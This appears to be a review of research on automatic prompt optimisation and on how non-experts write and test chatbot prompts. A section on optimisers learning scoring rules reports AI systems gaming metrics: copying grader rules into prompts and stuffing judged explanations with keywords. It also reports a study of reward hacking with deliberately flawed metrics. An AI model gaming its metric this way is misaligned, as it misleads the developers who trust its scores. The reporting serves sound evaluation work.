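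The paper also measured how much the descriptions of failures contribute. With GPT-4.1 Mini writing the revisions, ReAPO reached 68.5% on HotpotQA. When the agent saw only the overall score, it found no improvement and kept the original prompt, which scored 39.3%. GPT-5 reached 66.8% from the overall score alone, probably because it could already predict fairly well what such a system needs. It did much worse without the details on a less familiar task, scheduling meetings for a business. The original prompt scored 51.4% on that task, GPT-5's revision based only on scores got 36.1%, and its revision based on full traces got 71.1%.

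ReAPO keeps only one version of the prompt, so a mistake in one revision can carry over into later ones. On a task about insurance claims, an early revision told the system to return its answer as plain text instead of submitting it through the required tool. Every later revision kept this instruction, and some runs ended without an answer that could be scored. ReAPO finished at 80.2% and GEPA, which could go back to other versions in its pool, at 90.3%. When the researchers forced every run to end with a submitted answer, ReAPO scored 94.4% and GEPA 89.6%. ReAPO beat GEPA on three of the other four business tasks, and neither improved the fifth. All the researchers work for UiPath, which sells agents and provided these tasks.

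*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its main comparison, a coding agent revised the prompt in one pass and beat GEPA on three of four benchmarks, with an average gain of 16.6 points to GEPA's 10.9. GEPA is designed to use a separate selection set but did not have one in this comparison. When given one, along with access to the test environment, GEPA won on a retail customer-service benchmark that it had narrowly lost.

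### How much the scores vary

Because of the randomness in a model's answers, a prompt's score changes from one test to the next. *Simplicity is Enough* therefore ran each prompt five times and calculated 95% confidence intervals. These are the scores with GPT-4.1 Mini, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Original prompt | ReAPO's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.3 (38.5–40.1) | 68.5 (67.9–69.3) |
| HoVer | 43.9 (42.1–45.8) | 54.3 (52.3–55.6) |
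| PUPA | 80.5 (79.8–81.4) | 91.4 (90.3–92.4) |
| IFBench | 48.4 (47.8–48.8) | 50.8 (50.1–51.4) |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 (44.0–49.3) | 50.7 (48.7–52.7) |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.0 (56.7–61.2) | 61.6 (59.8–63.5) |

The gain on HotpotQA is far too large to be due to chance. On AIME and LiveBench-Math the intervals overlap, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks or absent. The overlap on AIME is slight, though, and a prompt that GPT-5 wrote scored 54.0% there (51.3–56.7), clearly above the original. Better prompts probably help a little with competition maths, but a single test would be weak evidence of this.

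Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME from 49.3% to 59.3%. When *Simplicity is Enough* retested their published prompt alongside other methods, none scored above 50.7%. The original prompt also scored somewhat lower than before, and the two tests may have differed in small ways, but much of the ten-point gain was probably luck.

Even these intervals only show how much one finished prompt's answers vary on the same 30 AIME problems. Another 30 problems might favour a different prompt, and a second search could produce a better or worse one. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran GEPA 16 times, twice for each combination of model and benchmark. In four of these runs, GEPA returned the starting prompt because none of the 30 or more revisions in the pool beat it on the selection set. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization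 Helps* (2026) ran each search only once because of the cost, and warns that its intervals don't cover differences between searches.

### Use in products

The most detailed account of GEPA in a product comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, mostly in Latin America. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions such as "Where is my card?" Experts at the bank revised the agent's prompts by hand. GEPA improved the prompts of the judges, models that check the agent's conversations for particular faults, such as long-winded replies.

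To train the judges, three analysts labelled each conversation and explained their decisions. The majority label counted as the correct answer, and GEPA used the explanations as feedback. On the check of card delivery data, the judge's accuracy rose from 58.1% with a short handwritten prompt to 73.0%. On two other checks, it rose by only 3 to 4 points. The largest gain, from 68.9% to 88.9%, was on whether the agent had verified the customer's input. But that test set had only about 27 conversations. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.8%, which is about three fewer correct conversations than the optimised judge.

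The new prompts also made different models agree with each other more often. With the handwritten prompt for one check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini agreed no more often than chance, because the smaller model gave the same verdict on every conversation. With GEPA's prompt, their agreement rose to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gupta and colleagues used the judges to reject weak versions of the agent before trying them on many customers. The customer satisfaction score for card delivery was eventually 37 percentage points higher than with the old agent. GEPA's share of this gain is unknown and may be small, because the new agent could track a card and send a replacement, while the old one could only look up general information and pass customers to a human.

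Dropbox also used GEPA on a judge, one that rates from 1 to 5 how relevant a document is to a search. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes adapting this judge to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that companies can run themselves. GEPA's *use cases*, a list of applications from its developers, reports a 45% reduction in the judge's error. Before running GEPA, Dropbox had a fixed task, a metric, and a set of documents that people had rated with written explanations.

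## Tests in 2026 of when prompt optimisation helps

GEPA's largest gains came with small models and one-line starting prompts, so they don't show whether a search is still worthwhile with a stronger model. Several papers from 2026 tested optimisers on newer models and more kinds of task. In many of these tests, the search either didn't improve the results or made them worse.

### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

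*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,118 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, half for the prompt search and half for the test. The model receives a position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and must return the best move. Each puzzle takes one to five moves, and the model must get all of them right. Scoring is exact and costs almost nothing, so the study cost only about $800.

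Every search began with "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Besides GEPA and MIPROv2, the researchers tested four optimisers from DSPy. SIMBA compares successful attempts with failed ones, then adds a rule or a worked example to the prompt. COPRO rewrites only the instruction, and BFS and BRS add only worked examples. They ran each optimiser three times on each of eight models, except that SIMBA doesn't work with one of them, which makes 141 runs. These are the average shares of test puzzles solved, in per cent:

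| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | With that optimiser | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | SIMBA | 5.9 | no |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | GEPA | 9.3 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | GEPA | 10.4 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | GEPA | 12.3 | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | GEPA | 16.3 | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | SIMBA | 33.9 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | none | no improvement | no |
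| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | SIMBA | 32.7 | no |

Most of the gains are small. DeepSeek's gain amounts to ten of the 559 test puzzles. Lesort and colleagues didn't adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, but chance alone doesn't explain the results. It would produce about two significant gains in the 43 comparisons where a search changed the prompt, and there were 14. In 21 of the 141 runs, the optimiser found nothing better and returned the starting prompt. The largest change was GPT-5.6 Luna's fall from 31.7% to 23.2% with BFS's worked examples.

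The two models that did best with the starting prompt, Luna and Muse Spark, did not improve significantly with optimised prompts, although they left two thirds of the puzzles unsolved. They were also the only two of the eight models that reasoned at length, averaging about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move respectively. The other models that write text answered in about a dozen tokens. Advice such as checking forcing moves first may add little for a model that already works through the position, though two models are too few to be sure.

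The result for Flash Lite is the most useful for a developer with a fixed budget. With SIMBA's prompts, the model overtook Luna and Muse Spark, which cost about ten times as much per move with the starting prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the new instructions for the optimisers, solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the starting prompt, but at 54 times Flash Lite's price.

### Moving a prompt to another model or task

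Lesort and colleagues also tested the best prompt found for each of seven models on the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt found for Jev, a weak model that can only choose from a list of options, raised accuracy on all seven other models. DeepSeek reached 17.6% with it, more than any optimiser had achieved on DeepSeek directly. A large gain on one model is a poor guide to whether a prompt will work on another. Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

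The puzzle prompts also did not clearly improve actual play. Three models played up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from ten starting positions, three times each. The researchers measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice. For Flash Lite, the average loss fell from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn, which is within the variation between runs. One of the other models was checkmated in 6 of 30 games instead of 9, and the other in 9 instead of 14, but these numbers are too small to show much.

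Developers face the same problem when a provider retires a model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither MIPROv2 nor manual rewriting produced a prompt that clearly beat the old one. MIPROv2's prompts led to fewer errors on the basic test, mainly because the model declined to answer more often, but they lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. The old prompt still worked quite well on the new model, while the new prompts failed to carry over to a second set of questions.

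The tasks that benefit can also depend on the model. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on four tasks with two inexpensive models. On HelpSteer2, which involves rating answers, all six beat the starting prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only one did with Amazon's Nova Lite. On another rating task, one optimiser succeeded with Haiku and four with Nova Lite.

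### Small tests on strong reasoning models

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, argue that a developer should treat every optimised prompt as a hypothesis and test it against the original. They worked mainly with Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash and ran some tests on gpt-6, with reasoning switched on for both. Their eight tasks were financial analysis, contract extraction, a maths task of their own and five public benchmarks.

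The comparison covered four optimisers. GEPA and ESPO rewrite the prompt freely, though ESPO adopts a rewrite only if it passes a statistical check. The other two are structured searches, which divide the prompt into parts such as the role, the examples and the output format, and change one part at a time. One picks changes at random, while the other favours changes suggested by a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

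On qwen3.8-flash, structured search from the original prompt barely changed the average scores (out of 1). The score on financial analysis was .6664, compared with .6666 for the original prompt, and the scores on contracts and maths were the same as the original's to four decimal places. GEPA gained .0024 on financial analysis.

Some of these results were inevitable because the original prompt already scored .977 on contracts, and the model solved all 60 problems in a set from the AIME mathematics competition. The tests were also very small. By default, the search used five examples, the choice between prompts used eight, and the final test used 20. Yang and Li treat differences of up to .01 as noise because scores varied by about that much when they repeated a test on the same day. But scores vary more depending on which 20 examples are in the test, so their results are compatible with a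 real gain of several points. The result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more reliable because the test used 190 questions. Prompts prepared in five different ways scored between .853 and .868, and GEPA went through 28 rounds without accepting a revision.

The score collapsed in some runs. On financial analysis, three of five runs ended near .13, and the other two scored only about .57. On contracts, one of three runs fell from about .97 to .17. In the paper's summary, Yang and Li attribute this to "unconstrained search". That is broader than the evidence supports, because all the collapses happened when their own search started from rules based on the model's profile. None of the 12 runs that started from the original prompt collapsed. Rules like these can add worked examples, which Yang and Li think interfere with the reasoning of strong models. Luna's loss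 with BFS on the chess puzzles fits that explanation.

### Missing knowledge, cut-off output and wrong format

Yang and Li explain the missing gains by dividing a model's failures into three kinds:

- Missing knowledge: the model lacks a fact or ability that the task requires.
- Cut-off output: the model runs out of space before it finishes.
- Wrong format or procedure: the model could do the task but misreads the instructions or returns the answer in a form that the scoring program can't accept.

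They argue that a better prompt can repair only a wrong format or procedure. To test missing knowledge, they used 90 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. GEPA added rules from chemistry and physics to the prompt, but each of the six versions got only two or three of 30 test questions right. The rules didn't help because each new question needs a different fact. A prompt can supply knowledge when the same fact comes up repeatedly, such as a company's refund policy. Calderon and colleagues also found that a model may fail to recall a fact it has stored, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

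To test cut-off output, Yang and Li limited each response to 150 tokens. The score fell to .15, and none of six methods of improving the prompt raised it. A limit that low leaves a reasoning model little room to reach an answer. An optimised prompt might help under a looser limit, since optimised prompts made Muse Spark cheaper to run on the chess puzzles, probably by shortening its reasoning.

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* provides the best evidence that prompts can correct a model's output format. Its HelpSteer2 task requires ratings against set criteria in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku can produce this but writes prose unless the prompt specifies otherwise. The best optimiser raised Haiku's score from 68.0 to 74.8, and every optimiser that reached 74 had found the same structure. On the other three tasks, which accept prose, the best gains were between 0.6 and 1.1 points.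 Of the 72 runs with Haiku, 49% scored below the starting prompt. Each search had only 20 training questions, so larger training sets might have produced better results.

A person can also fix a wrong format by hand. People had already refined the prompt in *Reinforced Agent*, which may be why GEPA gained so little there.

### When the optimiser learns the scoring rules

On gpt-6, GEPA produced a large gain in financial analysis. Part of the new prompt reproduced the scoring rules, which GEPA had inferred from feedback on failed answers. The prompt required one of two templates for the summary, listed the metrics to name, and warned that violations would score zero.

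Yang and Li report a gain of .14, of which they attribute .035 to these rules and .105 to better instructions for the task. In their first test, the gain was .1875, from .7039 with the original prompt to .8914 with GEPA's. The figure of .14 comes from a second test, in which the same GEPA prompt scored .8441, or .8092 without the section of scoring rules. The full prompt's score therefore fell by .047 between the two tests, which is more than the .035 attributed to the rules. GEPA's prompt probably did beat the original, but the division into gaming and real improvement is little better than a guess.

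They also contrast this gain with the failure of structured search on the same task. But they had to exclude their structured searches on gpt-6 because an intermediary had sent some requests to a different model. The comparison therefore relies on qwen3.8-flash, where GEPA also gained nothing.

If the bank or company needs one of two templates, GEPA has corrected a wrong format by copying the scoring rules. But copying them is gaming if the template exists only to make automatic scoring easier, because the higher score then doesn't help the people who read the summaries.

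In one real product, an optimiser was improving a prompt for finding defects, and a second model judged the explanations. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the optimiser exploited the judge's preference for certain keywords by making the prompt wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the share of reported defects that were real did not change. The judge had looked reliable because it agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases developers had used to tune it, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

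Readable prompts at least make it easier to spot gaming of the metric. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave GEPA metrics with deliberate flaws. In one test, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the metric rewarded the model for following it. In another, the metric rewarded agreement with a user's delusion, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. GEPA's prompts usually described the trick plainly. Models trained on the same metrics by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When a language model deleted the offending lines from GEPA's prompts, the score on the flawed metric fell and answer quality rose.

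That clean-up was easier than it would be in practice, because Biddulph and Carroll told the editing model which trick to remove. In most of their experiments, they had also instructed GEPA to look for such tricks. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the metric has to notice the odd lines without help.

### Which edits help which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at individual revisions instead of finished prompts. They took 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy searches and compared changes in accuracy after different kinds of edit, adjusting for features of the earlier prompt such as its length. After correction for the number of comparisons, four associations remained:

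| Edit | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model to monitor its own reasoning | sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |
| Adds redundant or irrelevant information | sequential | −6.0 |
| Adds general warnings, such as "make sure to" | arithmetic | −10.3 |
| Demands brevity or simplicity | logic | −8.3 |

The result for brevity is plausible, since a model told to be brief may skip steps it needs. The evidence for the other results is weaker. The arithmetic result comes mostly from one easy dataset, MultiArith. Average accuracy on the arithmetic tasks was already 97%, so almost any edit could do more harm than good. The paper describes the sequential group as two datasets in one place and as one in another. Optimisers may also add warnings mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, so the warnings may not be what lowered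 the score. Gong and Wen acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown causes. Their results justify testing a prompt with and without its warnings, but not banning warnings from arithmetic prompts.

### What to measure before adopting an optimised prompt

A developer can check cheaply whether the wording matters for a task before paying for a search. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variation in scores between prompts into two parts:

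variation in scores = luck in the answers + real differences between prompts

If a prompt gets a share p of right-or-wrong questions correct, chance adds a variance of roughly p(1 − p) / n to its score, where n is the number of answers scored. If the model has an even chance of getting each question right, the typical error is about 11 percentage points with 20 answers and about 2 with 500. A real difference of three points between two prompts would be too small to detect with 20 answers.

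Gao and colleagues tried 16 prompts with a small Qwen model and collected 128 answers to each question. On the training questions for IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the real differences between prompts were larger than the random variation between answers. On AIME problems, they were smaller. GEPA accordingly improved results on IFBench but not on AIME. Adding more AIME problems made the search harder because different prompts worked better on different problems, so their advantages cancelled out. When the researchers searched with only the two problems that best separated the prompts, they found a prompt that also helped on other reasoning benchmarks, so a failed search doesn't prove that no better prompt exists.

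*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* recommends a quicker check that costs about $5. The user writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, tests them on 20 questions, and runs an optimiser only if the best one beats the original by more than two points. The check correctly identified the one task of four on which optimisation had worked. But 20 right-or-wrong questions are far too few, because the luckiest of ten equally good prompts would usually pass.

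After a search, the developer should run the original and optimised prompts on the same new examples. If the two prompts differ in correctness on one example in ten, and the optimised prompt is really 5 percentage points more accurate, detecting the improvement with 80% probability takes roughly 300 examples. Few of the tests described here were that large.

Optimised prompts are worth comparing with prompts that include labelled examples, as well as with the original prompt. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared ways of using up to 300 labelled examples with GPT-4o-mini on six datasets. Their optimiser, which revised prompts based on errors, averaged about 74%, slightly below the plain instruction's 74.5%. Adding the five examples most similar to each question to its prompt averaged up to 78.3%.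 On average, using the examples directly therefore did at least as well as using them to optimise the prompt, though the differences between the best methods on each dataset were not significant and the optimiser ran for only three rounds.

A simpler search may also be enough. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, had GPT-4.1 Mini write prompts from random examples and kept the one that scored best, much as APE does. Across the six benchmarks used to test GEPA, this method matched GEPA's average score with 55% fewer rollouts and cost an average of $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA still scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA, and Chen ran the comparison only once.

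The developer also needs a measure of quality that the optimiser doesn't use, such as people's ratings of a sample of answers. In the defect-finding product, checking whether the reported defects were real revealed the problem, which had not shown up in the judge's scores.

Finally, the old and new prompts should run on the same day, with a record of which model answered. Yang and Li gave qwen3.8-flash the same GPQA prompt twice, 48 hours apart, and its score fell from .873 to .650. They attribute this to a temporary change on the provider's side. A developer who tested the old prompt on the first day and a new one on the second would have blamed the new prompt for the drop.

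## BotDesigner: ten non-experts try to instruct a chatbot

Prompt optimisers test each candidate prompt on a set of examples before deciding whether to keep it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people without AI training would improve prompts as systematically. The researchers built BotDesigner, a tool for making chatbots by writing instructions in ordinary language, and watched ten people with little or no prompting experience use it. The tool could re-test every change on saved conversations, but none of the ten used this feature.

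### An hour with a recipe bot

Each participant had up to an hour to improve a chatbot that guided a cook through a recipe. The goal was to make it talk like a professional chef. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, and the participants could change only its prompt. The prompt served as what people now call a system prompt, so it had to work for any cook and any question. The task was therefore closer to a developer's than to an ordinary ChatGPT user's.

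Four of the ten participants were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview with Qian Yang of Cornell University, one of the researchers.

When one prompt serves many conversations, a change that improves one reply can make another worse. Telling the chatbot to make jokes might liven up a list of ingredients, but the chatbot might also joke when the cook has just burned a hand. Re-testing the prompt on saved conversations can catch such side effects.

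Two participants needed help to begin. Everyone worked by trial and error, changing one thing in the prompt at a time and chatting with the bot to see the effect. Most declared success after a single good reply or gave up on an idea after a single bad one.

One reply is very weak evidence of how well a prompt works. Suppose one prompt produces a suitable reply in half of all conversations and a better one in nine out of ten. A participant who tries each prompt once will accept the weaker one half the time and reject the better one a tenth of the time. If the participant instead required five good replies out of five, the weaker prompt would pass only 3% of the time, but the better one would pass only 59% of the time, so even five tries would often lead to rejecting the better prompt.

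### "Don't say"

One participant's struggle with a reply about mushrooms shows how misleading single trials can be. An instruction beginning "don't say" failed to remove the unwanted wording. A positive instruction about what the bot should say worked, but only without the prohibition.

A human assistant would have had no trouble following "don't say". GPT-3 may have failed because the prohibition put the unwanted words into the text it was continuing, which can make those words more likely to appear again. One example can't confirm this explanation.

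The solution required both adding the positive instruction and deleting the prohibition. Someone who undoes each failed change before trying the next could easily miss it. They would add the positive instruction while the prohibition was still there, see it fail, and conclude that positive instructions don't work. If they deleted only the prohibition, they would be back where they started. AutoPrompt's greedy search can get stuck for the same reason, but it tests each swap on a batch of examples, while the participants usually judged a change from one reply.

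### Why examples felt like cheating

The participants preferred to give the bot instructions and avoided giving it examples, which were one of the most effective ways to prompt GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had found that examples in the prompt raised the model's accuracy on quiz questions, and an example of a chef's reply would have conveyed a tone that is hard to describe.

Giving examples felt like "cheating", which makes sense if the aim is to get the bot to understand an instruction. A teacher checking whether a student understands a rule doesn't give the answer first, because the student could just copy it. Similarly, a participant who wrote the chef's reply into the prompt might feel they had done the bot's work for it, and might doubt that the example would help with any other question.

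That doubt is reasonable, since a model can copy an example too closely. Asking the bot about something the example doesn't cover is an easy way to check.

### Two causes

According to Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, the participants had these difficulties because they generalised too readily from single cases and expected the bot to behave like a person.

The second cause explains some habits unrelated to testing. Yang says in the interview that people were polite to the model and reluctant to repeat themselves. Telling the model three times to be succinct made a succinct answer more likely, but people felt this was impolite, even after the researchers told them it helped. Yang compares this with Clifford Nass's research from the 1990s, which found that people treat computers politely, much as they treat each other.

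The two causes probably overlap. When a new colleague follows an instruction correctly once, we can often assume that they understood it and will follow it again. One success is much weaker evidence with a language model, which may respond differently when the question changes slightly. People may therefore generalise from one reply because they carry over expectations from human conversation. The study had no comparison group that could separate the two causes, such as participants who first learned how GPT-3 produces text.

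Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues also compare their participants with people who write programs without being programmers, including many spreadsheet users. These people also tend to work opportunistically, trying something, checking it on the case at hand, and trusting the result more than they should. Non-experts who train machine learning systems by correcting their output have similar trouble.

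The comparison is useful, but prompts are harder to debug than spreadsheets. A formula gives the same result every time for the same numbers, and its author can trace a wrong total to a particular cell. Someone writing a prompt has no similar way to find the sentence that caused a bad reply, and the mushroom example shows that even a sensible sentence can be the cause.

A lack of programming knowledge also can't be the whole explanation, because the four professional programmers skipped systematic tests too, and they presumably knew why software needs testing. They may have seen the prompt as a conversation rather than as software, or they may have had little reason to test it carefully. The bot was an exercise that no real cook would use, and they had only an hour to learn a new tool and improve a chatbot with it. People might test more carefully when others will rely on the result.

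### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that the trouble starts before the user has written anything. They build on Donald Norman's account of two gaps between people and machines. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants to do and the actions the machine offers. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling from the machine's output whether the user has reached the goal. In a word processor, a person who wants a bold heading has to find the right button and then see whether the heading has turned bold.

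Norman's model includes a step in which the user forms an intention, but designers have mostly taken that step for granted. Someone using a word processor can make text bold without explaining why they want it bold. With a language model, the user has no button to find, so the gulf of execution shrinks, but they have to work out what they want in enough detail to put it into words.

Subramonyam and colleagues use the example of a toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce something usable but generic. A better request would explain that Taylor is the writer's best friend and is retiring, that the toast should be warm and funny and last about five minutes, and that it should mention golf. Someone who wrote the toast themselves would make many of these choices along the way. Someone who hands the job to a model has to imagine the task without doing it, which takes effort, so many people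 just state the goal. Subramonyam and colleagues call this imagining "envisioning", and they divide the gulf into three gaps:

- The capability gap: the user doesn't know what the task should consist of, such as which points a summary should keep and which it should drop.
- The instruction gap: the user has an intention but doesn't know which words will get the model to carry it out.
- The intentionality gap: the user has no clear idea of what a good result would look like, and so can't judge the one they get.

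The intentionality gap differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation. The toast is easy to read, but a user who never decided what it should be about has nothing to compare it with.

All three gaps could affect someone working on the recipe bot. The goal "like a professional chef" doesn't specify what a chef does that the bot doesn't. A chef might explain why the oil has to be hot, or ask what the onions look like before moving on. The mushroom example illustrates the instruction gap. The intentionality gap is another reason people might stop after one good reply, since someone with only a vague idea of a chef's manner may accept the first reply that sounds lively.

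Subramonyam and colleagues also explain why trial and error can be a poor substitute for planning. People tend to fixate on the first solution they see and make small improvements to it, even when a very different one would be better. Each round also takes time, because the user has to read the new output and think of another request.

This theoretical paper draws on research into how people write and solve problems, and it doesn't test the three gaps in an experiment. But it leads to a different prediction from the BotDesigner study. If people struggle because they expect a model to behave like a person, their difficulties should shrink as models get better at understanding ordinary requests, but a better model will help much less if the problem is that they haven't worked out what they want.

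*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. The program has a model write 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways they differ, and turns these into sliders with labels such as "formality" and "directness". Sixteen people revised texts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One participant wanted the description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't think how to put it, and was pleased to find a slider called "dissonance".

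All the participants had experience writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing or editing every day, so practice evidently doesn't remove the problem. The model was small, with 4 billion parameters, but this matters less than usual because the question is what people think to ask for.

The answers may exaggerate the gap, though. People can come to want something because a slider offers it, and they may underestimate what they would have thought of on their own. Participants also felt equally successful with both methods, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 for each. The main difference was in effort. Each text took an average of 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with typed instructions. In this study, having to find the words made revision slower and more tiring, but people were no less satisfied with the text.

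### Repeating the exercise with current models

A study of ten people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Even if a quarter of such users tested systematically, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The group was also unusually technical, so the general public would probably test even less. A bigger uncertainty is whether some of the participants' habits caused trouble only because of weaknesses in the model they used, the GPT-3 of 2022.

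Reviews of the field still report the problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the gulf of envisioning a core challenge and notes that users consistently give too little detail. But it cites the BotDesigner study for the second point, so that point is not independent evidence about newer models.

The closest thing to a repeat of the study comes from Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*. In the summer of 2026, they gave 27 American middle-school teachers about an hour to set up and test a chatbot for their students. The teachers described its purpose, its personality and its rules in their own words, and could choose among six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate the replies:

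| What the replies had to match | Chatbots that passed (of 27) |
|---|---|
| The user's message | 24 |
| The personality and tone | 22 |
| The rules | 19 |
| The purpose | 16 |

The ten participants had been trying to change, roughly, the recipe bot's personality and tone. With current models, most teachers got the tone they asked for within the hour, which suggests that GPT-3 caused part of the difficulty in 2022.

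The lower scores are harder to interpret. The difference between rules and purpose depends on three chatbots. Riahi and colleagues point out that a purpose often describes a broad teaching goal, which a single reply may not reflect. One of the six models had only 3 billion parameters, which may explain some of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings exactly matched those of two researchers 83% of the time, but on the same sample they had used to improve the rating instructions, so agreement may be lower on other conversations.

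Some of the teachers tested more thoughtfully than the BotDesigner participants had. One asked a chatbot about the water cycle, its intended subject, and then about something else, and it declined to answer the second question. Another told a chatbot not to give away the answer and found that the instruction worked on one model but not on another. Prohibitions evidently work more often than they did in the mushroom example, but people still have to check them on the model they intend to use.

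Signs of the gulf of envisioning also appeared. One teacher said that a limit on the length of the purpose forced them to stop and organise their thoughts. Others didn't understand what some of the settings were for and asked for examples.

### Testing is still rare

An hour in a workshop gives people little time for testing. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 educators in higher education over a much longer period. The educators had taken an online course that covered prompting and the evaluation of AI output, and they built 214 chatbots. The researchers had complete records of the conversations with these chatbots from February 2025 to July 2026. They used a language model to sort the educators' testing into four kinds, and checked a sample by hand:

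| Testing | Share of chatbots | Share of educators, by their most thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests and revisions | 14% | 23% |
| A small number of tests | 29% | 38% |
| Casual exploration | 39% | 23% |
| None, or almost none | 19% | 16% |

Three quarters of the educators did not repeatedly test and revise their chatbots, even though they had taken the course and had months to do it. Of the chatbots that were tested at all, 61% were tested on only one day. Xiao and colleagues see the same pattern as in the BotDesigner study. Their top category requires only that someone tried the bot, revised it and tried again, which is easier than BotDesigner's systematic tests.

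The records also cover what happened when other people used 36 of the chatbots. The educators had already tried 91% of the ordinary kinds of request that came up, but only 6 of the 23 combinations of chatbot and misuse that the researchers found, such as students looking for answers or wanting an essay written. Educators playing students tend to play cooperative ones. The ten BotDesigner participants also tested their bots only on conversations they happened to think of.

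Giving direct answers accounted for 38% of the failures in conversations with real users, compared with 4% in the educators' own tests. In 92% of the cases with real users, the chatbot had been told not to give direct answers. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because giving an answer may count as a failure only if the educator had prohibited it. But the instruction did fail some of the time, and most of the educators concerned had never tried to make their own chatbot give an answer.

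Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a chatbot was tested and how often it failed, but with only 36 chatbots the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Educators may also have tested a bot more when it was working badly, which would hide a benefit of testing. Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to educators testing the wrong situations, which fits the figures on misuse.

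People rarely run tests when a tool makes them optional, so some designers now build the tests into the process. With *PromptDecipher* (2026), a teacher corrects a chatbot's reply directly. The program then infers what the correction implies, proposes a small change to the prompt, and runs the new version on a set of test scenarios.

### Habits that matter less, and a new one

Trial and error is a reasonable way to get a single good answer. Someone who wants one toast can keep asking for changes until they like it, even if the same prompt wouldn't work for anybody else. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that people refined the results in roughly 86% of 9,830 conversations with Claude. This doesn't contradict the BotDesigner findings, because improving one answer is different from testing a prompt on several cases. The BotDesigner participants' approach was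 a problem mainly because their prompt had to serve other people.

Even for a single answer, trial and error works only if the user can recognise a bad one. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* found that users in the same conversations checked important facts 8.7% of the time and questioned faulty reasoning 15.8% of the time. The true rates are probably higher, since the conversations don't show when someone looks up a fact elsewhere. The people in this sample had chosen to use Claude, so they may be more practised than the general public.

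The reluctance to give examples seems to have weakened. Around 41% of the conversations in Anthropic's data included examples of good output, and 31% of the educators' prompts contained at least one worked example, although their course had taught them to include them. Leaving examples out also hurts results less than it used to. Instruction training made plain requests far more effective, and GEPA's best prompts contained no worked examples but still beat MIPROv2's.

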